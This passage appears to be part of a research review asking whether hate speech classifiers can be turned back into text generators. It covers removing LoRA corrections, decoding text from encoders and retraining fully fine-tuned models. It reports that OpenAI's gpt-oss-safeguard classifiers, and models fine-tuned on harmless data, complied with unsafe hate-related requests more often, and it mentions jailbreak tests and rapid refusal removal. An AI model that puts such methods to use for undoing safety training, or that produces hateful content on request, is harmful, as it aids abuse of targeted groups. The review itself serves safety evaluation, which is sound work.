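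Whether a model can still write also depends on how many of its weights training changes. Engineers can leave them all unchanged and train only a soft prompt. Wang and colleagues got 91.3% accuracy on the sentence pairs that way, less than a percentage point below ordinary fine-tuning, and removing the soft prompt restores the original model. LoRA can also be undone if its added weights are distributed separately, although they can still disrupt the output while attached, as the fall in readable verdicts from the Danish Llama detector suggests. A middle option is to freeze part of the network. When Zheng and colleagues kept the bottom layers fixed while training on a series of tasks, accuracy on the tasks rose from 11% to 44%, while the other remedies they tried reached 22% at most.

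The most direct protection is to keep rewarding the model for writing. After seeing the collapse, Yoon and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the written explanation + loss on the label.

Another language model supplied the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct label. Trained on both terms, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced output in the right format 98–100% of the time, and a judge model rated more than 99% of it readable. It classified about as well as a conventional network on one hospital task and better on the other two. The second term may not account for the whole result, because the choice of stopping point also helped. The researchers chose the version partly for how well its text agreed with its labels.

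### Detectors that learn to explain their labels

Hate speech researchers have also been moving toward detectors that explain their decisions, mainly because moderators and users want reasons. Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Explainable Hate Speech Detection via Model Distillation*, proposed distilling this ability from large language models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. More recent detectors get a good deal of training in writing about hate.

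In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller T5 model to write an explanation of each post followed by a label. They trained the models first on a general collection of toxic posts and explanations, then on up to 256 examples per label from the target dataset. Next, they had each model write explanations for the correct label and for every incorrect one, and trained it to prefer those for the correct label. At that stage, the models could evidently still write flexibly enough to argue for any label they were given, including a wrong one.

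The explanations reduce accuracy only slightly, and sometimes not at all. On a dataset of covert hate, the Llama detector had an average F1 across labels of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for a version trained on all the data with labels only. On another dataset, the label-only version scored higher (0.72 compared with 0.64), but it had been trained on about 16 times as much data.

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, built a detector for hateful memes that writes out its reasoning, a label and an explanation. They first trained it on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score covered whether the label and format were right and how closely the explanation matched a reference.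 Accuracy reached 82.0%, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier result. They also had to reward a minimum length of reasoning to discourage the model from skipping straight to the answer. So a reward for correct labels does little by itself to preserve written reasoning, even in a detector designed to produce it.

Better classification may give developers a further reason to train on explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on labels and explanations consistently classified better than models trained on labels alone, across six datasets about conversation quality. But on a set of Arabic propaganda memes, Kmainasi and colleagues found that plain classifiers were more accurate than their model that gave explanations. Detectors that give only labels are also cheaper to run, so they are unlikely to disappear.

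The argument that classification training narrows a model is weak for detectors that explain their decisions, because to explain a coded post they have to state its implied insult in plain words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has likewise retained general ability. Still, these models practise analysis in a moderator's voice, and their training never rewards them for composing a hateful post. Neither Nghiem and colleagues nor Kmainasi and colleagues compare their detectors' general writing with that of the base models, so they can't say how much writing ability the detectors kept.

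*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) introduces a model that follows instructions across several hate speech moderation tasks. Its ethics statement lists "generation of more hateful content" among the possible misuses, and adds that simpler methods already exist, such as inserting profanities or using models that rewrite text in another style.

A detector can be called explainable without being able to write. Vargas, Trager and colleagues call their system self-explaining in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) because they train its attention, the mechanism that weighs some words more heavily than others, to match words that annotators marked as morally relevant. Its explanation is a set of highlighted words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares several detectors trained on similar markings, all built on BERT encoders. Training an encoder to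 highlight words does not train it to compose sentences, so these detectors are no more able to write hate speech than any other BERT classifier.

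## Turning a classifier back into a text generator

Anyone who has a classifier's weights can modify them, so a detector that can't generate text when released might be able to after further work. This work is trivial for many current detectors, because their engineers left the base model's weights unchanged and added a small, removable adapter. A detector whose weights have all changed needs retraining, and an encoder also needs a different method of producing text. But in most of these cases, the same person could get a generator that is at least as good, with less effort, by starting from a public general-purpose model.

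### Removing a LoRA correction

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation so that one large model could serve many tasks, each with its own small set of added weights. Every adapted layer computes with

W = W0 + BA,

where W0 is the frozen original matrix and BA is the correction. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted layers behave exactly as they do in the base model.

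For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, W0 holds 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Classification training changes only those 65,536 numbers. Subtracting BA from W restores W0, apart from rounding error. If the correction comes as a separate file, W0 is unchanged and no subtraction is needed.

In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) built a moderation system around this property. They wanted a phone to run a chat model and a guard model without storing two large networks, so they used one Llama model for both. When the correction is on, the hidden states go to a classification output layer that scores the text for harm, including hate speech. When the correction is off and the original output layer is in place, the system is the unmodified chat model.

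On a set of labelled chatbot exchanges, the version of the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an F1 of 0.88 with about 10 million added weights. A guard model with 8 billion weights, all fine-tuned on a different split of the same data, scored 0.85. So a classifier of this design can be accurate while the base model underneath keeps all of its writing ability.

But removing the correction also removes whatever the detector learned from its labels. This leaves the base model, which writes hate speech no better than it did before the detection training. That counts against the claim that better detectors make better writers of hate speech. Keeping what the detector learned would mean leaving the correction on and accepting any damage it does to the prose.

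The recovered model also depends on which model the engineers started with. *AEGIS* (2024) reports using 11,000 samples to fit a LoRA correction to Meta's Llama Guard, which was already a detector. Removing that correction would give Llama Guard, not a chat model.

Engineers can also merge the correction by computing W once and distributing only the result. Hu and colleagues recommend this for speed. Someone with only the merged weights can't subtract BA to recover W0 without knowing BA, but they can download W0 if the base model is public.

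Developers have little reason to give up LoRA for the sake of accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, either changing every weight (full fine-tuning) or adding about 8 million new ones (LoRA). At conventional settings, full fine-tuning was 2–3 percentage points more accurate. For the encoder they tested, the two methods were equivalent after they tuned both learning rates in the same way. They did not repeat this tuning for the next-word model.

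### Retraining a model whose weights have all changed

Full fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so there is no separate part to remove. Someone who has only the detector would have to train it further on ordinary text, and the amount of training needed depends on what went wrong.

If a model answers every request with a label, retraining has to lower the scores it gives to label words. This should be quick, for the same reason that models quickly learn to answer only with labels. If the model produces nonsense, as the medical classifier of Yoon and colleagues did, retraining has to make its hidden states and language-model output layer compatible again. If the model has actually lost knowledge, it can only relearn it from text that contains it.

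Measurements of how fast ability returns come from other tasks, and they are less conclusive than they look. Zheng and colleagues took a Llama 2 chat model whose refusals of harmful test requests had fallen from 100% to zero after further training, and trained it for ten passes on ten examples of refusals. Its refusal rate rose back to about 99%. Ten examples seem unlikely to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the model had probably kept that knowledge. However, the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well.

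In another experiment, a Llama 3 chat model was trained on eight tasks in turn. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered during training on a different one. Recovery therefore doesn't always require the original data, and a classifier might regain some of its ability to generate text from training on text unrelated to hate speech.

Their experiment with invented biographies is better evidence that knowledge survives than that recovering it takes little retraining. The retraining was a single pass over half of the original questions, but that half covered 50,000 people with six facts each, or around 300,000 questions if each fact had one. A much smaller number might have been enough, but the result doesn't show whether it would have been.

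### Making an encoder write

Encoders are harder to use as generators because they never learned to continue a text from left to right. A program can still get text out of an encoder by having it predict one masked word at a time. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, started with a row of 40 blanks. Their program picked a position at random and filled it with a word drawn from the 100 that BERT rated most likely. It repeated this step many times, often masking and replacing words it had already filled in.

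Generating the sentences took no extra training, and they were fairly fluent. Human annotators rated 100 samples from each model on a four-point scale. The smaller version of BERT averaged 2.65 and the larger one 2.37, compared with 2.80 for GPT, OpenAI's next-word model from 2018.

How the program fills the blanks matters a lot. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) used a procedure that accepts BERT's most confident predictions first and never revises them. With 15% of a text masked, about the share BERT was trained on, the procedure restored 61% of the missing tokens. With 60% masked, it restored 24%. When it started from only blanks, the output became so repetitive that about 62% of its four-token sequences were repeats.

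Text diffusion deals with this by changing the training. For each text, a program draws a number t at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The model then learns to reduce

loss = (1/t) × Σ −log P(original token | partly masked text),

where the sum runs over the masked tokens. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating just because they have more blanks. Some training texts are almost entirely blank, so the model also gets practice at starting from very little. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the random masking rate as the main difference from BERT's own training. To write, the program begins with blanks only, keeps a few of the model's predictions, and repeats until none are left.

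Researchers have used this to turn encoders into chatbots. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, a 2025 model, could follow instructions but focused on single-token answers, as Amador Díaz López notes. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) got longer replies from the same family of encoders without changing the architecture. They trained on two collections of instructions and answers, making ten passes through the data on eight data-centre GPUs. A university group could do this, but it is far more work than leaving out a file.

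The larger of their two chatbots performs somewhat better than GPT-2, which came out in 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, it scored 40.9%, compared with 39.4% for a medium-sized GPT-2. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small next-word chat model from Alibaba, scored 36.9%, although it had scored 48.2% before its chat training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores 25%, the larger chatbot got 29.6% and the Qwen chat model 35.0%.

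These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how well a model writes prose. *HobbyLM* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, because its developers turned one next-word model with 500 million weights into both an ordinary chat model and a diffusion chat model. The diffusion version picked up a conversational style but made up more facts, which is a serious fault in a chatbot but matters much less to someone who wants to generate abuse. The diffusion version also generated text about 2.7 times as fast on one type of GPU, which would help someone who wanted text in bulk.

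The diffusion model's samples were incoherent at first. Without changing the weights, the developers got several sentences of fluent prose by adjusting how the program filled the blanks, which included taking more steps and penalising repetition. Anyone who had tested only the first settings would have concluded that the model couldn't write, and a researcher testing a hate speech encoder could easily make the same mistake.

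### An encoder that had been a classifier

Those conversions all began with models that had not been trained to classify. A hate speech encoder has had that training and has lost its word-prediction layer. Amador Díaz López ran one experiment close to this situation with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. One copy had been trained to choose the right answer in English reading exams. Amador Díaz López reattached the original RoBERTa's word-prediction layer to this copy and had it write out answers to school science questions, given the four options for each.

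It got 0.4% of them right. Guessing among the options would have scored about 25%, so it was evidently failing to produce any of them. RoBERTa without the exam training got 17%, which is also poor. Amador Díaz López then trained both models to fill in answers, using about 100,000 examples:

| Training given to each model | RoBERTa trained on exams first | RoBERTa without exam training |
|---|---|---|
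| None | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| Bias terms and parts of the output layer | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| All weights | 41.8% | 44.2% |

The former classifier almost caught up, and the remaining gap of 2.4 points could easily be chance, since the test had only 500 questions. In the middle row, changing little besides the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, was enough to bring the former classifier level with the other model. Bias terms are a tiny share of a network's weights, so the classifier's body must have kept most of what it needed. The original failure probably came largely from a mismatch between that body and the borrowed output layer. The same could be true of the classifier that Yoon and colleagues trained until it wrote nonsense.

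This is far from writing a paragraph of convincing prose. The answers were short phrases that the model could copy from the question, and the program set the number of blanks from the length of the correct answer. Amador Díaz López tried freer writing, but only with a BERT model that had not been a classifier. On paraphrasing questions, its Rouge-L score rose from 0.10 to 0.47 after 5,000 examples and reached 0.58 after full training on 100,000. Paraphrasing also allows a lot of copying. Still, if a former classifier recovers at a similar rate, getting short texts out of a hate speech encoder would take a modest amount of training.

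### HateBERT

Most hate speech encoders learn about hate only from labels, but HateBERT was first trained to predict the words of hateful posts. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took the smaller version of BERT and continued its fill-in-the-blank training on 1.48 million posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This took 18 days on a single GPU. They then fine-tuned copies on labelled data to make detectors.

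The extra training improved detection more on some datasets than on others. The average F1 across labels rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on a dataset of abusive tweets and from 0.48 to 0.52 on one of hate speech against women and migrants, but it barely changed on a broader set of offensive tweets.

Caselli and colleagues gave BERT and HateBERT five short sentences about a person or group, each with the last word masked. HateBERT consistently filled the blank with profanities or abusive terms, while BERT very rarely did. In this case, the training that improved HateBERT's detection also made hateful output more likely, as the repurposing argument predicts.

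The experiment shows that HateBERT ranks abusive words higher than BERT does, but it is much weaker evidence of how well HateBERT can write. Filling one blank in someone else's sentence is very different from composing a post, and BERT could presumably have produced many of the same words if a program had ruled out its first choices. To get whole passages from HateBERT, someone would need the methods that work on other encoders. Those passages would probably read like the output of other small converted encoders, with a much more abusive vocabulary.

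### Why the base model is usually the easier place to start

The main counterargument is that anyone who can retrain a classifier can also retrain its base model. Removing the correction from an unmerged LoRA detector gives the base model, so the two starting points are the same. For a fully fine-tuned guard model, such as the one Inan and colleagues built from Llama 2, starting from the base model avoids having to repair any damage from classification training. An encoder's base model is also poor at generating text, so it makes more sense to start from another public model that already generates text left to right.

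A classifier could still have an advantage if training on labels had weakened its refusals. This would save little work for someone prepared to retrain a model anyway, because a small amount of harmful training data can undo refusals in open models. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measured rapid weakening with only ten examples.

Retraining a classifier to write is a roundabout way to get hateful text, because an existing model may produce it without retraining. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to get realistic test cases for hate speech detectors, without changing the model's weights. GPT-3.5 produced 5,874 short messages, some hateful and some deliberately harmless, and 4,731 of them passed an automatic check that they fitted their intended category.

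The reply fails when the base model is private, as does the argument that a release adds no risk. If a company builds a detector from an unreleased model and ships it as frozen weights plus a separate LoRA correction, it has published the private model as well, because the frozen weights are that model. If the language-model output layer is missing, someone would have to train a new one. Publishing the correction alone would be safe but useless to outsiders. Hu and colleagues' correction for GPT-3 was a file of about 35 megabytes, which did nothing without the 350-gigabyte base model.

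If the company merged the correction into the weights or fine-tuned every weight, outsiders could not recover the original model by subtraction, but they could still retrain the detector to write. The RoBERTa experiment suggests that retraining might restore much of the private model's ability, although a test of short answers from a small encoder is limited evidence. Merging the weights is therefore weak protection for a model the company considers too dangerous to release.

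The reply can also fail when the classifier learned from hateful text that its base model never saw. Training a detector only to predict labels should do little to improve its ability to write such text, but HateBERT learned to predict words in the posts themselves. A social media platform could train a large next-word model, instead of a small encoder, in the same way on millions of posts that its moderators had removed and that no public dataset contains. The resulting detector might write abuse in a more authentic style than its base model could, and outsiders could not easily reproduce that detector.

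HateBERT is a weak example of this exception. The model is free to download from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but Caselli and colleagues also released the Reddit posts, without the names of users and communities. Someone who wanted a model that writes like those communities could train a modern next-word model on the posts, and it would probably write much better prose than HateBERT.

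## Safety classifiers compared with the models they were built from

Sending the same requests to a classifier and its base model and comparing the answers is the most direct way to test whether detection training makes a model more dangerous. OpenAI published such a comparison in October 2025. On the harder of the two main tests, OpenAI's classifiers gave more unsafe answers about hate than their base models did, mostly by a few percentage points. But other models have changed by as much or more after training on harmless data, so learning to detect hate may not be the cause.

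### Llama Guard

Meta made an earlier and much less detailed comparison when it released Llama Guard in December 2023. To build the training set, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations that the AI developer Anthropic had collected for safety research. One of Meta's models wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house testers labelled each message and reply. The finished set had 13,997 pairs of messages and replies, with 1,750 messages and 1,909 replies in a category for violence and hate.

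The researchers split the pairs 3:1 between training and testing, with about 10,500 used for training. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for 500 steps, or about one pass through the training pairs. This was light training compared with that of Yoon and colleagues' medical classifier, which wrote nonsense after 11 passes.

On Meta's test set, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.75 for violence and hate in users' messages, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4, a much more capable general-purpose model. The test favoured Llama Guard because the labels followed the policy it was trained on. Still, nobody would expect Llama Guard to write better than GPT-4, so detection scores are a poor guide to which of two models writes better.

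Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may produce unethical or unsafe language if used as a chat model, mainly because it has had no safety training for that use. Outside testing found no risks beyond those of the base model, but they published no numbers from it. Without knowing how many requests the testers tried or how often each model complied, readers can't tell whether the testing would have detected a modest rise in compliance.

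The choice of base model also made this an easy test to pass. Llama 2 comes in a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat version, which Meta also trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama Guard was built from the pretrained version, which rarely refused requests to begin with, so classification training could hardly have made it much more likely to write hate speech. A guard model built from a chat model is a better test.

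### Better detection in gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is such a model and comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate number of weights in billions. OpenAI made each by further training the gpt-oss model of the same size. The gpt-oss models are general-purpose reasoning models that anyone can download, and they usually refuse harmful requests.

In its main detection test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right label under every policy. The 120b model's accuracy rose from 32.5% before the classification training to 46.3% after it, and the 20b model's from 32.1% to 43.6%. Both classifiers narrowly beat the 43.2% scored by gpt-5-thinking, a far stronger general-purpose model.

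The gains were smaller on public test sets. On the one that Markov and colleagues released with their moderation classifier, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.83 for the larger model and from 0.79 to 0.83 for the smaller one. On ToxicChat, it rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the larger model and from 0.76 to 0.80 for the smaller one. All these tests cover more than hate speech, and OpenAI gives no separate detection score for hate. The models clearly improved at moderation, but how much they improved at recognising hate is uncertain.

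### Unsafe answers about hate

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) advises against using the classifiers as chatbots. OpenAI tested them in that role anyway, because people who download the weights can use them however they like.

The harder test uses long, realistic conversations. The table gives the share of answers that the grading model judged unsafe, which is 1 minus the score that OpenAI reports:

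| Category | gpt-oss-120b | 120b classifier | gpt-oss-20b | 20b classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 10.2% | 17.2% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| Non-violent hate | 10.5% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Threatening harassment | 16.8% | 23.3% | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| Extremism | 6.8% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 7.9% |

The classifier did worse than its base model in all eight comparisons. The biggest change was in the threatening hate category, where the larger version gave unsafe answers about two-thirds more often than its base model. The smallest change was less than one percentage point. OpenAI describes the results on this test as "some minor degradations in certain categories", alongside improvements in others.

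It is hard to know how seriously to take any single figure, because OpenAI gives no error bars and doesn't report how many conversations it used. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each model answered n separate conversations, the standard error of the difference between two unsafe rates p and q would be

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

A rise from 10.2% to 17.2% would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level with about 180 conversations per model. The rise in non-violent hate from 10.5% to 12.8% would need about 1,500 conversations per model, and the rise in extremism from 6.8% to 7.7% would need more than 6,000. Both models presumably answered the same conversations, which could somewhat reduce the number needed.

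All eight figures rose, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one rise. If each figure were equally likely to rise or fall, and all eight were independent, the chance of eight rises would be 1 in 256. But the figures are not fully independent. The two classifiers probably had similar training, and a quirk of the test conversations or the grading model could have pushed several figures the same way. OpenAI also tested only its own models, using its own policies and graders. A small overall rise seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and other developers' classifiers might behave differently.

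Unsafe answers also became more common in 10 of the 14 comparisons in the test's seven categories unrelated to hate. In conversations about the intention to self-harm, the larger model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 13.6%, a bigger rise than in any of the hate-related categories. Both models improved in one category of sexual content. It would be odd for answers about self-harm to worsen more than answers about hate if the cause were something the models had learned about hate in particular.

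### Easier tests and general ability

The larger model's results are more reassuring on OpenAI's older, simpler test. Its unsafe rate for hate, harassment and extremist propaganda combined fell from 0.4% to zero, while the smaller model's rose from 0.4% to 2.3%. OpenAI plans to stop publishing results on this test.

OpenAI also tried known jailbreaks on both pairs of models. For prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate, the larger model's unsafe rate was 0.7% before and after classification training, and the smaller model's rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. These rates are far below those for the long conversations, even though the prompts were designed to defeat refusals. One likely reason is that OpenAI added the jailbreaks to requests from the older, simpler test. A developer who ran only these two easier tests would have concluded that the larger classifier was no more likely to write hate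 than its base model.

The tests also show no consistent relationship between better detection and more unsafe answers, though two models are too few to settle the matter. The larger model gained more in detection, 13.8 points compared with 11.5. On the harder test, its unsafe answers also rose more, by an average of 4.2 points across the four hate-related categories compared with 3.4, as one would expect if learning to detect hate made a model more dangerous. But on the two easier tests, only the smaller model got worse.

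General ability hardly changed. OpenAI tested the models in a chat setting on MMMLU, the MMLU exam professionally translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model's average went from 81.3% to 80.9% and the smaller model's from 75.7% to 76.8%. At the lowest effort, the classifiers scored 4 and 5 points higher than their base models.

Exam questions are weak evidence of how well a model writes prose, but these classifiers can evidently still hold a conversation and answer a wide range of questions. This counts against the narrowing argument, at least for detectors that write out their reasoning. It also makes garbled text an unlikely explanation for their higher rates of unsafe output.

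Training the models as classifiers made them better at avoiding stereotypes. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't give enough information for an answer, and a biased model tends to answer them with a stereotype. The larger model's accuracy on these questions rose from 0.87 to 0.93, and the smaller model's rose from 0.79 to 0.91. But on the harder chat test, the same training made the models more likely to give an unsafe answer about hate.

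### Other guard models

Results for other guard models vary widely with the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that two of ten public guard models answered harmful prompts, instead of labelling them, in an estimated 13.6% and 11.1% of responses.

A smaller test found much less of this. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) sent 20 harmful prompts to three guard models: IBM's Granite Guardian, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's 2023 model. Llama Guard 3 gave harmful content in one of its 20 responses (5%), and the other two models gave none.

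Hossain and colleagues sorted the answers by keyword, and 90% of Llama Guard 3's answers counted as neither a refusal nor harmful content. Many of these were probably just labels. As with the models that answered every question with "True" or "False", this result shows more about how a guard model usually responds than about what it is able to write. Neither Young nor Hossain and colleagues compared the guard models with their base models, so these tests can't show whether classification training made the models more or less likely to produce harmful content.

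### Harmless training can also raise toxicity

Fine-tuning often disturbs a model's safety training, whatever the data is about, and any explanation of OpenAI's results has to allow for this. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured this disturbance in six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They gave each model one pass of LoRA training on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content.

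They then had the models continue 2,400 prompts for up to 50 tokens. The prompts included 1,000 chosen at random from Gehman and colleagues' collection, 1,000 highly toxic ones from the same source, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A hate speech classifier scored the continuations, so the results measure hate speech more closely than Perspective API scores do. The table gives the share of continuations that the classifier labelled toxic. Microsoft has not released pretrained versions of its Phi models.

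| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Toxicity rose in every model except Llama-2-7B, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Two models returned almost to their pretrained rates, and Gemma-2B rose well above its own. The simplest explanation is that training on Dolly undid much of the developers' safety work. The models didn't have to learn anything new about hate, because they had learned to continue hateful text before their developers trained them to avoid it.

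Hawkins and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-2B that someone had altered to refuse less often. Of its continuations, 0.8% were toxic, slightly more than the ordinary chat version's 0.6%. A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily write more toxic continuations, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about refusals.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion, each separately on Dolly and Alpaca, two sets of harmless instructions, using versions with no safety-related questions. They then sent the models 440 unsafe requests, ranging from hate speech to bad medical advice, and had another model judge whether each answer gave substantial help. Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations.

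They also trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned Llama model complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. That 9-point gap is larger than any of the rises in OpenAI's hate figures. Much larger models may vary less between seeds, but even if OpenAI measured its two released classifiers accurately, repeating the same training might have produced noticeably different ones.

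When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less. So the main cause was the new content or style of the answers, not further training itself. Training a detector also rewards answers unlike a chat model's, whether bare labels or a policy analysis.

Developers can apparently prevent the effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the model complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during training or when the model answers.

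### Complying with a request and writing potent hate

When the models did not refuse a hate speech request, Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the answer with Perspective API. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of the Mistral model's answers. The Llama model complied with more unsafe requests overall, but the average toxicity of its answers to hate speech requests barely changed. One answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless. The same model could also refuse a request on one attempt and write racist text on another.

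OpenAI's measure partly avoids this problem, because the grading model checks whether the answer itself breaks a policy. But the measure counts a clumsy insult the same as polished propaganda. The figures therefore show that the classifiers produced unsafe text more often than the base models did, but not whether that text was more convincing, original or hurtful.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which considers whether the model complied and whether it gave specific, relevant information. This works well for requests for instructions. But hateful propaganda can be effective without useful information, so judging its potency would probably require human readers, or at least a grader designed to assess persuasiveness.

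### Training on short answers

The experiments with Dolly and Alpaca trained models to write full replies, whereas many hate speech detectors are trained to output a single word. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used training closer to that of these detectors in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, including BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. They then sent the models 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

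For the four datasets with answers that a program could check, they report the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task. This table gives the share of its replies that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
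| Single letters (ARC) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes or no (BoolQ) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in the other five. Training on yes-or-no answers nearly doubled the rate for the smallest Llama model and cut it by four-fifths for the smaller Qwen model, which started with by far the highest rate. So harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, and its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

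The two highest figures, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that many of the replies were incoherent, because the models had learned to answer with one character and did so even when the prompt required something else. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe. The researchers describe this as a lack of capability mistaken for a lack of safety. Anyone comparing a label-only hate speech detector with its base model could make the same mistake, and should check that the replies are readable before counting the unsafe ones.

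The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on school maths, the larger Llama model's final unsafe rate was well below its original rate on one set of prompts and above it on another. OpenAI's results were split in a similar way, with the larger classifier looking slightly safer than its base model on the old test and less safe on the new one.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also disrupt guard models. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned their three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. On a larger set of harmful prompts, WildGuard's rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. In a category covering hate, harassment and discrimination, the rate rose from zero to 18.8%, though this was probably only three answers out of 16. It didn't change in two similar categories. Granite Guardian had refused 17 of the original 20 prompts before fine-tuning and refused none afterwards,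 but its answers were incoherent rather than harmful.

### What could explain the rise

Training a model on harmless data can make it less safe. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show that learning to detect hate made its classifiers more likely to write it, since any substantial further training might have weakened their refusals.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals without making it worse at recognising harm. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a Llama 3 chat model before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. It found one pattern of activity that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and another that distinguished complying from refusing. After fine-tuning, the model's activity on harmful requests had shifted considerably towards compliance, but was still easy to tell apart from its activity on harmless ones. The paper concludes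 that the model could still recognise harmful requests but had become more compliant. If the same thing happened to gpt-oss-safeguard, its recognition of harm could have improved while its refusals weakened.

Six other OpenAI tests also point to a general weakening. They measured how well the models kept to restrictions that developers often set and users are not supposed to override, such as keeping a password secret. The smaller classifier did worse than its base model on all six tests and the larger one on four, even though OpenAI had trained both classifiers on examples of conflicting instructions. In one test, the smaller model's score for withholding a forbidden phrase fell from 0.66 to 0.44. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why. These tests have nothing to do with hate, so a general loss of trained restraint seems a better explanation than new knowledge about hate.

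Training for moderation could still have an effect of its own. A chat model is trained to avoid hateful material, but a guard model has to read it closely and discuss it, and its training presumably rewards this. That might make the model more willing to engage when someone asks it to write hateful text, in which case detection training would be part of the cause. The experiments with harmless data show that a model can become less safe without any training on hate, but they can't rule out an additional effect from such training.

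A researcher could separate these explanations by training several copies of one chat model to label hate speech and several more to label something unrelated, such as product reviews. Both groups would need the same number of examples, the same answer format and several random seeds. If the hate speech detectors wrote hateful text more often than the review classifiers, training on hate speech would be the likely reason. None of the studies above made that comparison. The comparison would be even more useful if people also rated how convincing each text was, without knowing which model wrote it.

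## Whether recognising hate and producing it rest on the same knowledge

The claim that a model that is better at detecting hate is also better at producing it assumes that both depend on the same knowledge. Language models pretrained on more hateful text tend to recognise it better and write it more often. But developers can later reduce the hateful output without removing the knowledge that lets the model recognise hate. The patterns of activity inside a model that best identify a subject also often do little to make the model write about it.

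### Leaving toxic text out of the training data

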